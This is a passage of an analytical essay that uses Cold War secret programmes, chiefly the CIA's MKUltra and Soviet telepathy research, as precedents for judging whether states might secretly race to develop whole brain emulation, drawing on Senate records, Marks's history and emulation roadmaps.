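# Secret state programmes on speculative mind technologies, and what they suggest about brain emulation

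## The question and the terms it needs

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union secretly paid for research into mind control, telepathy and remote viewing (the claimed ability to describe a distant or hidden place without using the senses). When the funding began, nobody had shown that any of it worked. Officials on both sides often paid for it anyway because they believed, or feared, that the other side was ahead.

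That history bears on a more general question. When a state fears that a rival leads in an unproven technology of the mind, how often does it start a secret programme, and how large does that programme become? These questions need separate answers because a government might start a small secret programme at nearly every alarm but almost never a large one, so a count of small programmes is poor evidence about large ones.

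A *speculative mind technology* is a proposed way to read, control, extend or copy minds, which a state starts funding before anyone has shown that it works. A *perceived gap* is a belief that a rival is ahead in some capability, whether or not that is true. Officials usually act on this belief before anyone can check it.

The old record is of some interest today because of whole brain emulation (“emulation” for short), which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Emulation fits the definition of a speculative mind technology, and if it ever looks achievable, governments will have to guess how far along their rivals are.

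### What emulation would involve

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, divides brain emulation into three steps. First, technicians chemically preserve a brain, cut it into manageable pieces, and image each piece finely enough to show the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and the thinnest fibres linking the cells, which can be 50 nanometres across or less. Next, software reconstructs the brain from the images by tracing each cell, finding each synapse, and estimating how the parts behave, and it records everything in a database. Finally, a computer simulates the brain, updating every cell from moment to moment according to the signals that reach it. The simulated brain also needs a simulated body, and perhaps some surroundings, so that it has something to perceive and something to move.

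*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work a little differently, into recording the activity of living brains, reconstructing their wiring, and modelling them with both kinds of data. Live recording matters because a preserved slice shows how cells connect but reveals much less about how they behave. No one is close to doing all this for a human, but the field has complete wiring maps of small animals, such as the male fruit fly (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*).

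"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". Suppose a brain's state changes from one moment to the next by some rule *f*, and a computer model's state by a rule *F*. The model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f* after translating between the two descriptions of the state. Noise and chaos rule out an exact match over time, so Sandberg and Bostrom accept a copy that behaves within the range expected of the original.

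According to Sandberg and Bostrom, emulating a brain would require a full inventory of its parts and the local rules by which they interact, but could be done largely without a theory of how the whole brain produces intelligence. Emulation therefore looks like a problem on which more funding could bring progress, though it may prove impossible. They assume that somewhere between single atoms and the whole organ there is a level of detail below which the fine workings no longer matter to behaviour. If brains have no such level, no practical scan will capture enough detail.

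### Why a state might want it first

Skilled people take decades to raise and train, but a state that had emulated one good engineer could run a thousand copies for the price of the computer time. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, calls this "copyable human capital".

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers how brain emulation could affect state power. Emulations could run faster than people and might soon outnumber them. A government could test one exhaustively for loyalty, save it, and make billions of copies to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, replacing each copy with a fresh one before its views could drift. An economy that ran on such workers might double in size every few weeks. Shulman concludes that one nation could quickly gain economic and military superiority over others that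 lacked or banned emulations, perhaps enough to disarm them. Anyone who believes this has reason to fear that a rival will develop emulations first.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* records a simpler version of the argument from Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He argues that money alone doesn't buy power today, because someone has to manage the people it hires. Copies of one person would already share a goal, so a thousand times the resources could mean a thousand times the capacity. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that digital people would not age or die, so their values could persist for a very long time, which in the worst case could mean a stable totalitarian state.

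How suddenly the advantage would arrive depends on which ingredient comes last. Sandberg ran 100,000 random scenarios, and computing power came last in 56 per cent of them. The first human emulation is then expensive, and there is plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals work well before anyone can afford a human one. Neuroscience came last in 35 per cent. Computers are already cheap in that case, so the first success could bring a great many copies at once, or very fast ones, possibly after outsiders had long dismissed the field. An intelligence service could therefore take little comfort from a rival's lack of visible progress. Sandberg says the inputs are personal guesses, but the broad result, that emulation could go from negligible to "geopolitically relevant" within a few decades, doesn't depend on getting them exactly right.

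There is a serious argument that brain emulation isn't worth much. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, puts the running cost at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour for a copy that thinks at most about five times as fast as a person. Running one copy round the clock for a year would cost roughly $175 million to $700 million. The memo concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for mental work. If that is right, most of the economic argument for emulation fails. Governments may still pursue it for fear of a rival, because that fear depends on what officials believe about the rival's chances, and Cold War officials funded telepathy research on much weaker evidence. The estimate probably matters more to how large a programme becomes than to whether one starts, because a very large programme on a doubtful technology needs many more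 people to believe in it than a small one does.

Racing in secret might also make the outcome worse. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. They think that if computers can be made secure, open development would be safer than closed, but a government worried about a rival would tend to choose closed development.

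### Base rates and reference classes

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, and it serves as a starting estimate for a new case. The *reference class* is the set of past cases chosen as comparable.

Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* gives the best-known illustration. In the 1970s Kahneman, a psychologist, put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After a year of weekly meetings, when the team had written a couple of chapters, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Although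 Fox already knew about those teams, he had guessed about two years, like everyone else. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

Here the reference class is teams that developed a curriculum from scratch, and the base rate of failure is 40 per cent. Kahneman treats such a figure as a starting point and adjusts it for whatever is special about the new case. Fox rated the team slightly below average, so its risk of failure was slightly above the base rate. Kahneman points out that the forecast's near-perfect accuracy was a fluke. One should expect a well-chosen class to give a roughly correct forecast at most.

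Choosing the class well is the hard part. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, notes that an event's probability can depend on how we classify it, and argues that every standard interpretation of probability has this problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, explain that requiring past cases to match the new one in every respect leaves the class empty, and that each way of relaxing the match can give a different answer. They argue that the problem is less severe for an insurer or a hospital that makes thousands of predictions, because when two models disagree about many people, the outcomes will count against at least one of the models. This remedy is not available for a single forecast.

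We need a single forecast for emulation, but we have no exact precedent, since no public record shows a state chasing a rival's lead in it. We could group emulation with telepathy, because nobody has made either work, and then we would expect a cheap programme. We could also group it with the atomic bomb in 1939, because known science suggests a route and many of the obstacles look like engineering. In that case we would expect one of the most expensive projects a state has ever hidden.

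### Exploratory and crash programmes

An *exploratory programme* is a secret effort with few staff and contractors, cheap enough for an agency to fund without a national decision. A *crash programme* has national priority and takes a visible share of a country's resources.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the upper marker for size. In its peak year it took 0.4 per cent of American GDP and 1 per cent of federal spending, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison for the US Congress. The Apollo programme, which put Americans on the Moon, peaked at the same share of GDP. The bomb cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was about $148 million for the years to 1944. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that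 began from mistaken beliefs, calls efforts of this size "sprints" and estimates that 0.4 per cent of GDP would now be about $84 billion a year.

The two kinds of programme differ greatly in how much they spend. In an average year, the Manhattan Project spent about $4 billion in 2008 dollars, four thousand times as much as an agency with a budget of $1 million a year. Many programmes fall somewhere between, and for those the amount spent is more informative than the label.

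The two also differ in who has to approve them. An agency can start an exploratory programme on its own authority. The Manhattan Project needed President Roosevelt's approval, which was tentative in January 1942 and final that December, but Congress did not need to know what it was funding. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who asked about the project, and in February 1944, Stine reports, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque without knowing anything about it. So a programme can be both enormous and secret, at least during a world war. It is much less clear whether a peacetime government could manage this.

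### Four things to record about each case

To compare cases, we need to know what the state feared, how good its evidence was, what it spent, and what ended the work. Comparing them by spending alone would be misleading, as the Manhattan Project shows.

The fear in that case was a German bomb. The evidence was mostly the talent of German scientists, who had been the first to split a heavy atom, and the physicists who had fled Europe saw no reason why Germany should not stay ahead. But according to *Are you really in a race?*, Hitler decided against an atomic programme in June 1942, six months before Roosevelt's final approval. The $2.2 billion was therefore a response to a perceived gap that did not exist for most of the project's life. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, testing its first bomb in July and closing only in 1946, when a civilian commission took over.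 The reasons for starting a programme can differ from the reasons for continuing it, so the ending needs its own entry.

Most of the cases known in this detail are American or Soviet because those archives opened, the American ones much more widely. Other governments may well have had the same fears and acted on them, but any programmes that remain secret are missing from the count.

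## MKUltra: American mind-control research after the brainwashing scare

MKUltra was a secret Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) programme that funded research into controlling human behaviour, mostly with drugs. It ran from 1953 until the mid-1960s and grew out of two earlier CIA projects, BLUEBIRD and ARTICHOKE. All three began while American officials believed that the Soviet Union, and later China, had found ways to make people confess to crimes they had not committed, and perhaps to change their beliefs. The National Security Archive at George Washington University (2026) describes this as a perceived "mind control gap".

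Enough papers survive to compare what officials feared at each step with what they actually knew.

### From a cardinal's trial to BLUEBIRD

The US Navy acted first, starting Project CHATTER in the autumn of 1947 to search for drugs that would make people talk. It had heard reports that the Soviets were getting "amazing results" from such drugs. This account comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), a hearing record that also reprints findings from an earlier Senate inquiry, the Church Committee.

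The CIA began looking at drugs and hypnosis soon after its creation in 1947. Marks, a former State Department employee, obtained most of the surviving records through a freedom-of-information request. In *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* (1979), he argues that the work began in earnest only in 1949, with the trial of Cardinal József Mindszenty. Hungary's communist government had charged Mindszenty with treason, and he confessed in court with a glazed look, apparently to things he had not done. A CIA security officer wrote that "some unknown force" had controlled him, and guessed that it was hypnosis. Officials also remembered the Moscow trials of 1937 and 1938, when tough party men had meekly pleaded guilty to improbable crimes. The evidence at this point was mostly how a few defendants had looked and what they had said.

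That summer the CIA's head of scientific intelligence travelled to Western Europe to learn what the Soviets were doing. While there, he tried drugs and hypnosis on refugees and returned prisoners, then recommended that the agency train a team to do more of it.

In April 1950 Sheffield Edwards, the CIA's head of security, asked to bring the agency's scattered interest in these methods into one project, BLUEBIRD. He wanted teams of a psychiatrist, a hypnotist and a polygraph (lie detector) technician to check the good faith of agents and defectors. The director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, approved the plan on 20 April. A handwritten note on Edwards's memo, in a National Security Archive collection (2024), puts the funding at $65,515.

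The Korean War began two months later, so the confessions of American prisoners in Korea, a familiar explanation for the CIA's mind-control work, cannot have started it. The public panic over "brainwashing" also came too late. Marks traces the first printed use of that word to a September 1950 *Miami News* article by Edward Hunter, a CIA propagandist who worked under cover as a journalist. Hunter thus popularised the fear that the agency's later projects were supposed to address.

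### Korea and the approval of MKUltra

The war did supply more alarming evidence. In 1952 the Chinese government released recorded statements in which captured American pilots confessed to war crimes, including germ warfare. By the end of the war, according to Marks, 70 per cent of the 7,190 American prisoners held in China had made a confession or signed a petition against the war, and only 5 per cent had resisted throughout. Worse, for American officials, many of those who confessed did not retract their confessions when they got home.

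The same figures should have made officials doubt that China had a technique that could overpower any mind. British, Australian and Turkish prisoners rarely collaborated, although studies found that their captors had treated them about as badly as American prisoners. Such a technique should have worked on them too.

The CIA had little information about Soviet methods, and some people inside the agency knew it. In June 1951 its officers met British and Canadian counterparts to discuss controlling individual minds. The British representative began by saying that there had been nothing new in interrogation since the Inquisition. Everyone agreed that neither Soviet reports nor Western research offered conclusive evidence of any revolutionary progress. They also agreed to continue, because they thought even small gains in knowledge would justify the effort. Two months later the CIA changed BLUEBIRD's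 name to ARTICHOKE.

CIA officials disagreed sharply in 1952 about the evidence for communist mind-control programmes. In January the chief of the agency's medical staff wrote that there was "ample evidence", from many interrogations, that the communists were using drugs, physical duress, electric shock and possibly hypnosis. He found it hard not to become "rabid about our apparent laxity". An officer in the security branch, however, called the agency's data on the Soviet programmes "extremely poor" and said it was second- or third-hand rumour. Marks warns that this officer had an interest in saying so, since his branch was fighting the scientific intelligence office for control of ARTICHOKE. Still, nobody seems to have produced better data to prove him wrong.

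A third memo from that year, addressed to Allen Dulles, reads, "We cannot accept this lack of evidence as proof." The Intercept quotes it in *U.S. Gov't Ran Experiments on Prisoners of War in U.S. Custody*, an April 2026 report on newly released records. The memo's reasoning has some merit, since the Soviet Union was a closed society and the CIA might have failed to look in the right place. But several years of searching without success should lower one's estimate of Soviet capability at least a little. If officials never count failed searches as evidence, no finding about the rival will ever count against the programme.

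Dulles became director of the CIA early in 1953. On 3 April Richard Helms, a senior officer in the branch that ran covert operations, proposed a new programme on the "covert use of biological and chemical materials", and on 13 April Dulles approved it as MKUltra. At that point the agency had the prisoners' confessions and many second-hand reports, but the allies had agreed that no conclusive evidence supported them. Dulles did not commission a thorough study of how the confessions came about until the end of the year.

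### The LSD supply scare

LSD is the clearest example of how bad the intelligence could be. A chemist at the Swiss firm Sandoz had discovered the drug's effects in 1943, and a tenth of a milligram was enough to disorder a person's thinking. The CIA saw it as a possible truth drug and a possible weapon. One officer later told Senate investigators that he and his colleagues "were literally terrified" of what an enemy might do with it.

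Sandoz was the West's only producer of LSD until 1953, so the CIA worried about who was buying from it. According to Marks's reconstruction, military sources reported in 1951 that the Soviets had obtained some 50 million doses from the firm. The report was false, but CIA officials did not learn this for several years. In 1953 military intelligence reported that Sandoz wanted to sell 10 kilograms on the open market, enough for about 100 million doses. A high-level committee with members from the CIA and the Pentagon voted unanimously to buy all of it for $240,000. Dulles agreed, and two CIA officers went to Switzerland.

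Sandoz's executives told them that the firm had never made nearly that much. It had produced only about 40 grams in the ten years since the discovery, 1/250 of the supposed consignment.

According to a CIA document from 1975, the American military attaché in Switzerland did not know the difference between a milligram and a kilogram, so his figures were too high by a factor of a million. The 10 kilograms were actually 10 milligrams, or roughly a hundred doses. Marks thinks the same mistake probably lay behind the 1951 report, in which case the Soviet stockpile would have been 50 doses rather than 50 million.

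Asking the manufacturer, Sandoz, was enough to expose the error. The agency could have asked in 1951, because the Soviet doses had supposedly come from Sandoz too, but apparently nobody did for two years. Fifty million doses would have weighed about 5 kilograms, more than a hundred times what Sandoz had made by 1953.

The papers Marks cites for the Swiss trip date from October and November 1953, so that second scare probably came too late to have caused MKUltra's approval. It did, however, change who controlled LSD. Sandoz promised to keep the drug out of communist hands and to tell the US government about all future production and shipments. In 1954 the American company Eli Lilly worked out how to make LSD from chemicals that anyone could buy, and it gave its small supply to the CIA and the military. The mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead had helped the United States take the lead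 by the mid-1950s.

### What Hinkle and Wolff found

Late in 1953 Dulles asked Harold Wolff, a neurologist at Cornell University's medical college, to find out how the communists got their confessions. Wolff was treating Dulles's son for a head wound from Korea, and the two men had become close. Wolff and his colleague Lawrence Hinkle read the CIA's classified files and interviewed former communist interrogators and former prisoners. They gave Dulles a secret report and published a declassified version of it in 1956.

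The researchers concluded that brainwashing was ordinary police coercion. Soviet guards kept a new prisoner alone for four to six weeks, humiliated him, and controlled how he sat and slept. Most prisoners had broken down by the end of this period. Interrogators then questioned him night after night, never quite saying what he had done, until he would sign almost anything to make it stop. A former KGB officer told the researchers that more than 99 per cent of prisoners signed at this stage. Chinese jailers went on to re-education, putting the prisoner in a cell with others who studied Marx and Mao all day, criticised one another, and turned on anyone who lagged behind. Some prisoners went through something like a religious conversion, though it did not always last once they left the group.

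Hinkle and Wolff found no mind-control machines or special drugs. According to Marks, as their work and later studies came in, American intelligence moved towards the view that neither the Soviet Union nor China had made much use of drugs or hypnosis. Psychiatrists had not designed either country's methods. Isolation, exhaustion and the wish to end an ordeal were enough to explain a cardinal's glazed look and a pilot's confession to germ warfare.

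That should have closed the perceived gap, but the work continued. In Marks's reconstruction, officials reasoned that the Soviets' and Chinese failure to invent a brainwashing machine did not prove that nobody could. If one was even remotely possible, the communists might find it, so the United States had to find it first. This was a much weaker standard than in 1950, when officials were reacting to something they thought the Soviets already had. After the study they needed only to think it was possible, and that argument would support a programme on almost any unproven technology, including emulation.

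Hinkle and Wolff's findings concerned Soviet practice and did not show that a truth drug was impossible. LSD was still new to science in the mid-1950s, and whether such a drug could exist was an open question. A modest effort to investigate that question was defensible, even though experimenting on people without their consent was not.

Wolff had shown that the communists had no exotic technique, but he went on to help the CIA look for one, working with the agency on ways to erase memories and beliefs. He also ran the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, a foundation that the CIA used to pass money to researchers. John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist, told the Senate that by 1961 or 1962, eight or nine years after MKUltra began, he was satisfied that brainwashing by drugs or other esoteric means did not exist. He complained that *The Manchurian Candidate*, the film about a hypnotised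 assassin, had "made something impossible look plausible".

### Money, contractors and controls

Dulles gave MKUltra a first budget of $300,000, less than a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project spent in an average year, even after allowing for inflation. Roughly six professionals worked on it in its early days, under the chemist Sidney Gottlieb. Its budget and staff were those of an exploratory programme, and it remained exploratory even though it spread widely.

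Most of the research happened outside the agency. Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director in 1977, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the surviving papers described 149 subprojects and named 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions. The institutions included 44 colleges or universities, 12 hospitals or clinics, and 3 prisons. Senator Edward Kennedy gave the number of institutions as 86 at the same hearing. Most of these people and institutions did not know the money came from the CIA, because it reached them through foundations.

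Individual payments were usually small. Marks found payments of about $40,000 a year for a Boston hospital's LSD research, $85,000 for a New York allergist's, and $19,000 a year for a psychiatrist in Montreal. Gittinger guessed that the Human Ecology foundation handed out about $150,000 a year. The largest item discussed at the hearing was a $375,000 gift towards a new building at a private medical institution. The agency disguised it as a private donation, so federal funds matched it, and the recipient never learned its source.

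More than fifty of the MKUltra subprojects concerned the effects of drugs or alcohol, and 23 dealt with motivation, defectors, assessment and training. Eight were on hypnosis, and four were on stage magicians' tricks, which might help an officer slip something into a drink. One was an analysis of extrasensory perception, which American officials took up again later when they heard about Soviet telepathy research.

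Work on the brain itself was a small part of this. Turner listed, in a single line, one or two subprojects on "controlling the activity of animals", the heading that best fits attempts to steer an animal by stimulating its brain. If the number of subprojects is any guide, the CIA put far more effort into drugs that might make people talk than into learning how brains work.

MKUltra was unusual inside the CIA because it was exempt from normal controls. Dulles let Gottlieb's staff start projects without the usual contracts, and he told the agency's bookkeepers to pay on the signatures of Gottlieb and his superior. The staff deliberately kept few records. When a federal narcotics agent ran tests for them in secret apartments, Gottlieb wrote that it was "impossible to require" receipts from him. The head of the CIA's audit branch later said that such waivers had produced "gross administrative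 failures", and the Senate investigators noted the paradox that the most dangerous projects had the weakest supervision. The agency also kept its own medical staff out of the main testing programme.

The investigators found no evidence that anyone had told Congress or the executive branch outside the CIA about the programme. Even John McCone, the CIA director, did not get a full briefing on the secret LSD tests until 1963. A few officials could start the programme and keep it running for a decade because it was cheap enough not to need anyone else's approval.

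### The people experimented on

Three days after Dulles approved MKUltra, CIA officers met to discuss ARTICHOKE and agreed that they needed a place to use "large numbers of bodies" for experiments. They found people who were in no position to refuse or who did not know they were being experimented on.

At a federal prison hospital in Kentucky, addicts took experimental drugs in return for heroin or morphine, and a researcher there kept seven men on LSD for 77 days straight. In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron tried to wipe the minds of 53 patients clean in 1958 and 1959. More than half of the patients he treated this way never fully recovered their memories of earlier life. Cameron had devised the treatment before the CIA began to pay him, and he may never have known that the money came from the agency. In New York and San Francisco, narcotics agent George White gave LSD to people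 who did not know they were part of an experiment. Gottlieb estimated in 1979 that there had been about 40 such tests.

Frank Olson, an Army scientist who worked on biological weapons, died early in the programme. On 19 November 1953, at a retreat for CIA and Army researchers, Gottlieb and his deputy put LSD in the after-dinner drinks and told the guests about twenty minutes later. Olson became agitated and depressed. Nine days later he fell to his death from the window of a New York hotel room he was sharing with the deputy. Members of his family have questioned the official finding of suicide.

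The CIA had reason to be cautious before the death, because a Harvard doctor had told it about a woman in Switzerland who killed herself three weeks after taking LSD. Afterwards, the CIA's general counsel wrote of "culpable negligence", and Dulles sent critical letters to the men responsible, with a note saying that the letters were not reprimands. Nobody told the family about the LSD. The CIA also didn't tell the Army that the drug had led to a death, and the Army later began its own field tests, partly because it believed that LSD had never done lasting harm.

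The tests on unwitting people continued after Olson died. According to the CIA's inspector general, the formal programme of covert testing on American citizens began in 1955. The tests were also poor science. Kennedy told the hearing that the observers had no scientific training and could seldom reach a subject after the first few hours.

The most recent addition to this record concerns Korean prisoners. Marks wrote in 1979 that in October 1950 a BLUEBIRD team had used "advanced" techniques on 25 people who were "apparently" North Korean prisoners of war. The newly released papers include minutes of an August 1951 CIA meeting that mention a project in Japan and Korea, in which psychiatrists, psychologists and a polygraph operator had worked on Korean prisoners. The Intercept first attributed these experiments to the CIA, then issued a correction in June 2026 attributing them to the Army's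 Operations Research Office. The documents confirm that Americans experimented on Korean prisoners, but they don't establish whether Marks's 25 were among them.

### How the programme ended, and what survives

In the spring of 1963, a member of the CIA inspector general's staff discovered MKUltra and the LSD tests on unwitting people during a general review of Gottlieb's division. An inspection in 1957 had missed the tests.

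The inspector general, John Earman, found little to show for ten years' work. As of 1960 the agency had no effective truth serum, knockout pill or "recruitment pill", though he credited it with real progress in using drugs to support interrogation. He recommended ending tests on unwitting Americans, because the possible benefits did not justify the risk of exposure and the damage exposure would do to the CIA. He was willing to let such tests continue on foreigners. Gottlieb and Helms argued for keeping the American tests. Helms wrote that the agency had to keep up with enemy capabilities and maintain "an offensive capability". The director put off a decision and froze the tests, and later reviewers found no record that anyone had lifted the freeze.

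Turner dated the end of MKUltra to 1964, while the CIA told the Church Committee that the programme's budget shrank every year until it closed in the late 1960s. Either way, the CIA ended it because it feared a scandal, after ten years of poor results had not persuaded it to stop. The discovery that the Soviets had no secret technique seems to have played no part in the decision.

In January 1973 Helms, the outgoing director, ordered the destruction of MKUltra's files, and Gottlieb had the order carried out. When Senate committees investigated two years later, they had to rely mainly on the 1963 review. In 1977 a CIA employee answering freedom-of-information requests found seven overlooked boxes of files. A budget office had sent them to a records centre in 1970, against the usual practice, so they were not with the files that Gottlieb's staff destroyed. Their discovery led to the joint Senate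 hearing of 3 August 1977.

The boxes held mostly vouchers, approvals and accounts, so researchers can tell fairly exactly whom the CIA paid, but it is much harder to tell what the agency learned or whom it hurt. Parts of the surviving record are still secret. The CIA has removed passages from all five documents that the National Security Archive published in June 2026.

### Did the Soviet threat come first?

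The account so far attributes the programme to fear of a rival. Another explanation is that CIA officers wanted to control minds for their own purposes, and the Soviet threat gave them a respectable reason. The Intercept leans towards this explanation and calls the story of brainwashed American soldiers a "convenient excuse".

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the CIA wanted mind control for offensive use, and not only as a defence against brainwashing. The interest predates the brainwashing scare. During the Second World War the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner, looked for a truth drug and considered hypnotising a German prisoner to kill Hitler. Gottlieb's division descended from the unit that had these ideas. The programme's founders also put offence first. In his 1950 memo, Edwards asked for interrogation teams to support covert operations, and gave the psychiatrists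 defensive work for when they were not abroad. In his 1953 proposal, Helms started with clandestine operations and only then mentioned defence. The CIA sent Senate investigators a list of BLUEBIRD's aims with the protection of its own staff at the top, but it drew up that list in 1975, while it was under investigation, and I trust the 1950 memo more. One officer at the time told his boss that a plan he had just read was "pretty damn transparent" if it was supposed to pass as a defensive study.

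The way officials handled evidence also suggests that fear of the Soviets was not driving the work. If it had been, news that the Soviets had nothing special should have slowed the research. The allied meeting of 1951 found no conclusive evidence of a breakthrough, yet within two years the CIA had approved a programme with more than four times BLUEBIRD's initial budget. The Hinkle and Wolff study made no visible difference either. By 1955 the agency had another reason to hide its interest in LSD. It did not want to prompt the Soviets to start their own programme, which suggests that it did not think it was behind.

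But the fear was real. The Navy's project began with a report about Soviet drugs, and the CIA's own work stayed at a preliminary stage until the Mindszenty trial. Officials also expressed their alarm in secret memos, where they had no reason to exaggerate it for the public. The plan to spend $240,000 on 10 kilograms of LSD is probably the best evidence that the fear was more than an excuse. Gottlieb's group worked with tiny quantities and had no trouble getting them, so the agency's only use for 100 million doses was to keep them away from somebody else. Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, had a fair point when he told Marks that any director who had not tried to find out what the Soviets were doing with such drugs should have lost his job.

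The Senate investigators concluded that the programme began as defence and that the defensive aim "soon became secondary". They seem right about the shift, but defensive and offensive motives were both present from the start. Most likely, a few officers already wanted a mind-control capability, fear of the Soviets got them funding, and after about 1953 they no longer needed that fear to keep going. If so, the belief that a rival is ahead may be most likely to produce a secret programme where an agency already has people who want to build the technology, and disproving that belief later may do little to stop them.

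## Soviet psychic research and American beliefs about it

In the winter of 1959–60, two French magazines reported that the US Navy had used telepathy to send messages to a submarine. The story was false, but it helped Soviet scientists win support for psychic research. By 1972, an American intelligence report warned that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in the field. The report's figures for Soviet spending came from sources not much more reliable than the French magazines.

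Western researchers call the field parapsychology, the study of claimed abilities such as telepathy and psychokinesis (moving objects by thought). In the officially materialist Soviet Union, the word sounded mystical, which made it risky to use. Ebon (1986) explains in *Psychic Studies* that researchers there renamed telepathy "bio-communication" and dowsing "the bio-physical effect". They also borrowed the Czech word "psychotronics", which came to cover most of the field, including devices that supposedly act on minds at a distance.

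### The Nautilus story

The submarine was the *Nautilus*, the first to run on nuclear power. According to the magazines, as Kuchinov retells their claims in an essay on the episode, a Duke University student called "Smith" tried to send mental images to the submarine at a fixed hour on sixteen consecutive days in the summer of 1958. In one of the articles, published in *Science et Vie*, Gerald Messadié put the success rate at 70 per cent. Such a method would have been useful to a navy because ordinary radio barely reaches a submerged submarine.

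About twenty years later, Ebon visited Messadié, who freely admitted that he had fallen for a hoax. His source was Jacques Bergier, an Odessa-born writer who claimed to have worked in intelligence. Nobody has established why Bergier made the story up.

The US government denied the Nautilus story from the start, and confidential sources supported the denial. In 1963 an American magazine exposed the story as a fabrication, and the Soviet press printed excerpts. These details come from *Paranormal Phenomena* (Van Dyke and Juncosa, 1973), a briefing that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Despite the exposure, Soviet researchers were still asking American visitors about "the Nautilus experiments" in the early 1970s.

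Leonid Vasiliev, a physiologist at Leningrad University who had studied telepathy in the 1930s, made the most use of the story. In April 1960 he told a meeting of leading Soviet scientists that the American navy was testing telepathy on its atomic submarines. He said Soviet scientists had run successful tests 25 years earlier, and that it was urgent to "throw off our prejudices" and start again. An American intelligence report quotes the speech in its chapter *Significance of Parapsychology in the USSR* (1972).

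The story may also have reached the top of the Soviet military. Kernbach (2013), in *Unconventional research in USSR and Russia*, reports that in 1960 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, received documents about American attempts to use telepathy for military purposes, and that these prompted a Soviet programme. Kernbach calls this a hypothesis and takes it from a popular Russian book. He is sympathetic to the field, accepting that some of its unexplained radiations exist and attributing the Russian Academy of Sciences' rejection of them largely to a quarrel over money. His survey is more useful for names, dates and decrees than for judging whether anything worked.

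Van Dyke and Juncosa call the French articles the stimulus for the whole Soviet revival, which is probably too strong. Kernbach reports that the biophysicist Sergei Turlygin had opened a parapsychology laboratory in Moscow in 1955, and Kuchinov notes that Vasiliev published a pamphlet on the subject in 1959, before the articles appeared. Nikita Khrushchev's government was also more relaxed about such topics than Stalin's had been, so some revival was likely anyway.

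The timing suggests that the hoax helped. When Turlygin died in 1958, the Academy of Sciences made no clear decision about his laboratory, which passed to a colleague, D. G. Mirza. In 1961, a year after Vasiliev's speech, the Academy's president held a special meeting about the laboratory and decided in its favour. Vasiliev was a little like the CIA officers who had wanted a mind-control programme before the brainwashing scare, in that he already wanted to do the research and a rival's supposed lead gave him a better argument for it.

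Van Dyke and Juncosa advised officials in Washington to consider the *Nautilus* story before starting a psychic research programme. If a fictional American programme had encouraged Soviet spending, a real one might do so too.

### Telepathy research before the war

Soviet telepathy research began in the early 1920s at the Institute for Brain Research in Leningrad, under the neurologist Vladimir Bekhterev. He and the animal trainer Vladimir Durov tested whether performing dogs would obey silent mental commands. Vasiliev took over the work after Bekhterev died in 1927.

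Soviet psychic research became a military matter in the 1930s. Kernbach cites several authors who describe a programme that the defence commissariat ran from 1932 to 1937. Vasiliev's group in Leningrad studied whether one person could send pictures or suggestions to another. A second group, in Moscow, looked for a physical carrier for such transmissions, and neither group knew about the other. The secret police also paid for some occult research. Kernbach says that their records are still classified, so the evidence is mostly interviews and later popular books. If the accounts are right, the first secret Soviet programme in this field grew out of the state's own interest in the subject, not a rumour about American submarines.

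The main scientific question was whether telepathy was a kind of radio. The researchers put their subjects in metal chambers that block radio waves and compared the results with tests outside. The chambers made no difference, so Vasiliev concluded that telepathy was real but that no known electromagnetic wave carried it. A simpler explanation is that the successes came from chance or from hints that the experimenters gave without noticing, neither of which a metal wall would have changed. The test could show that telepathy was not radio only if the researchers already had good evidence of telepathy.

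The programme collapsed in 1937, during Stalin's terror. Some of those involved lost their posts. Alexander Barchenko, an occult researcher supported by the secret police, was shot, as was his patron in the agency. The state then supported little or no such work for nearly twenty years.

### The laboratories of the 1960s

Most of the groups that started after 1960 were small. Vasiliev's new laboratory in Leningrad had about ten people. In Moscow, I. M. Kogan led a "bio-information" section of the Popov Society, a voluntary association of radio engineers, from 1965. Edward Naumov, an enthusiast who gave lectures and received foreign visitors, ran another Moscow group from 1967. At Kazakh State University in Alma-Ata, V. M. Inyushin and a staff of six or seven studied "bioplasma", a supposed state of matter in the body that was meant to explain telepathy and psychokinesis. Van Dyke and Juncosa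 considered Naumov's and Inyushin's groups the two most important in the country.

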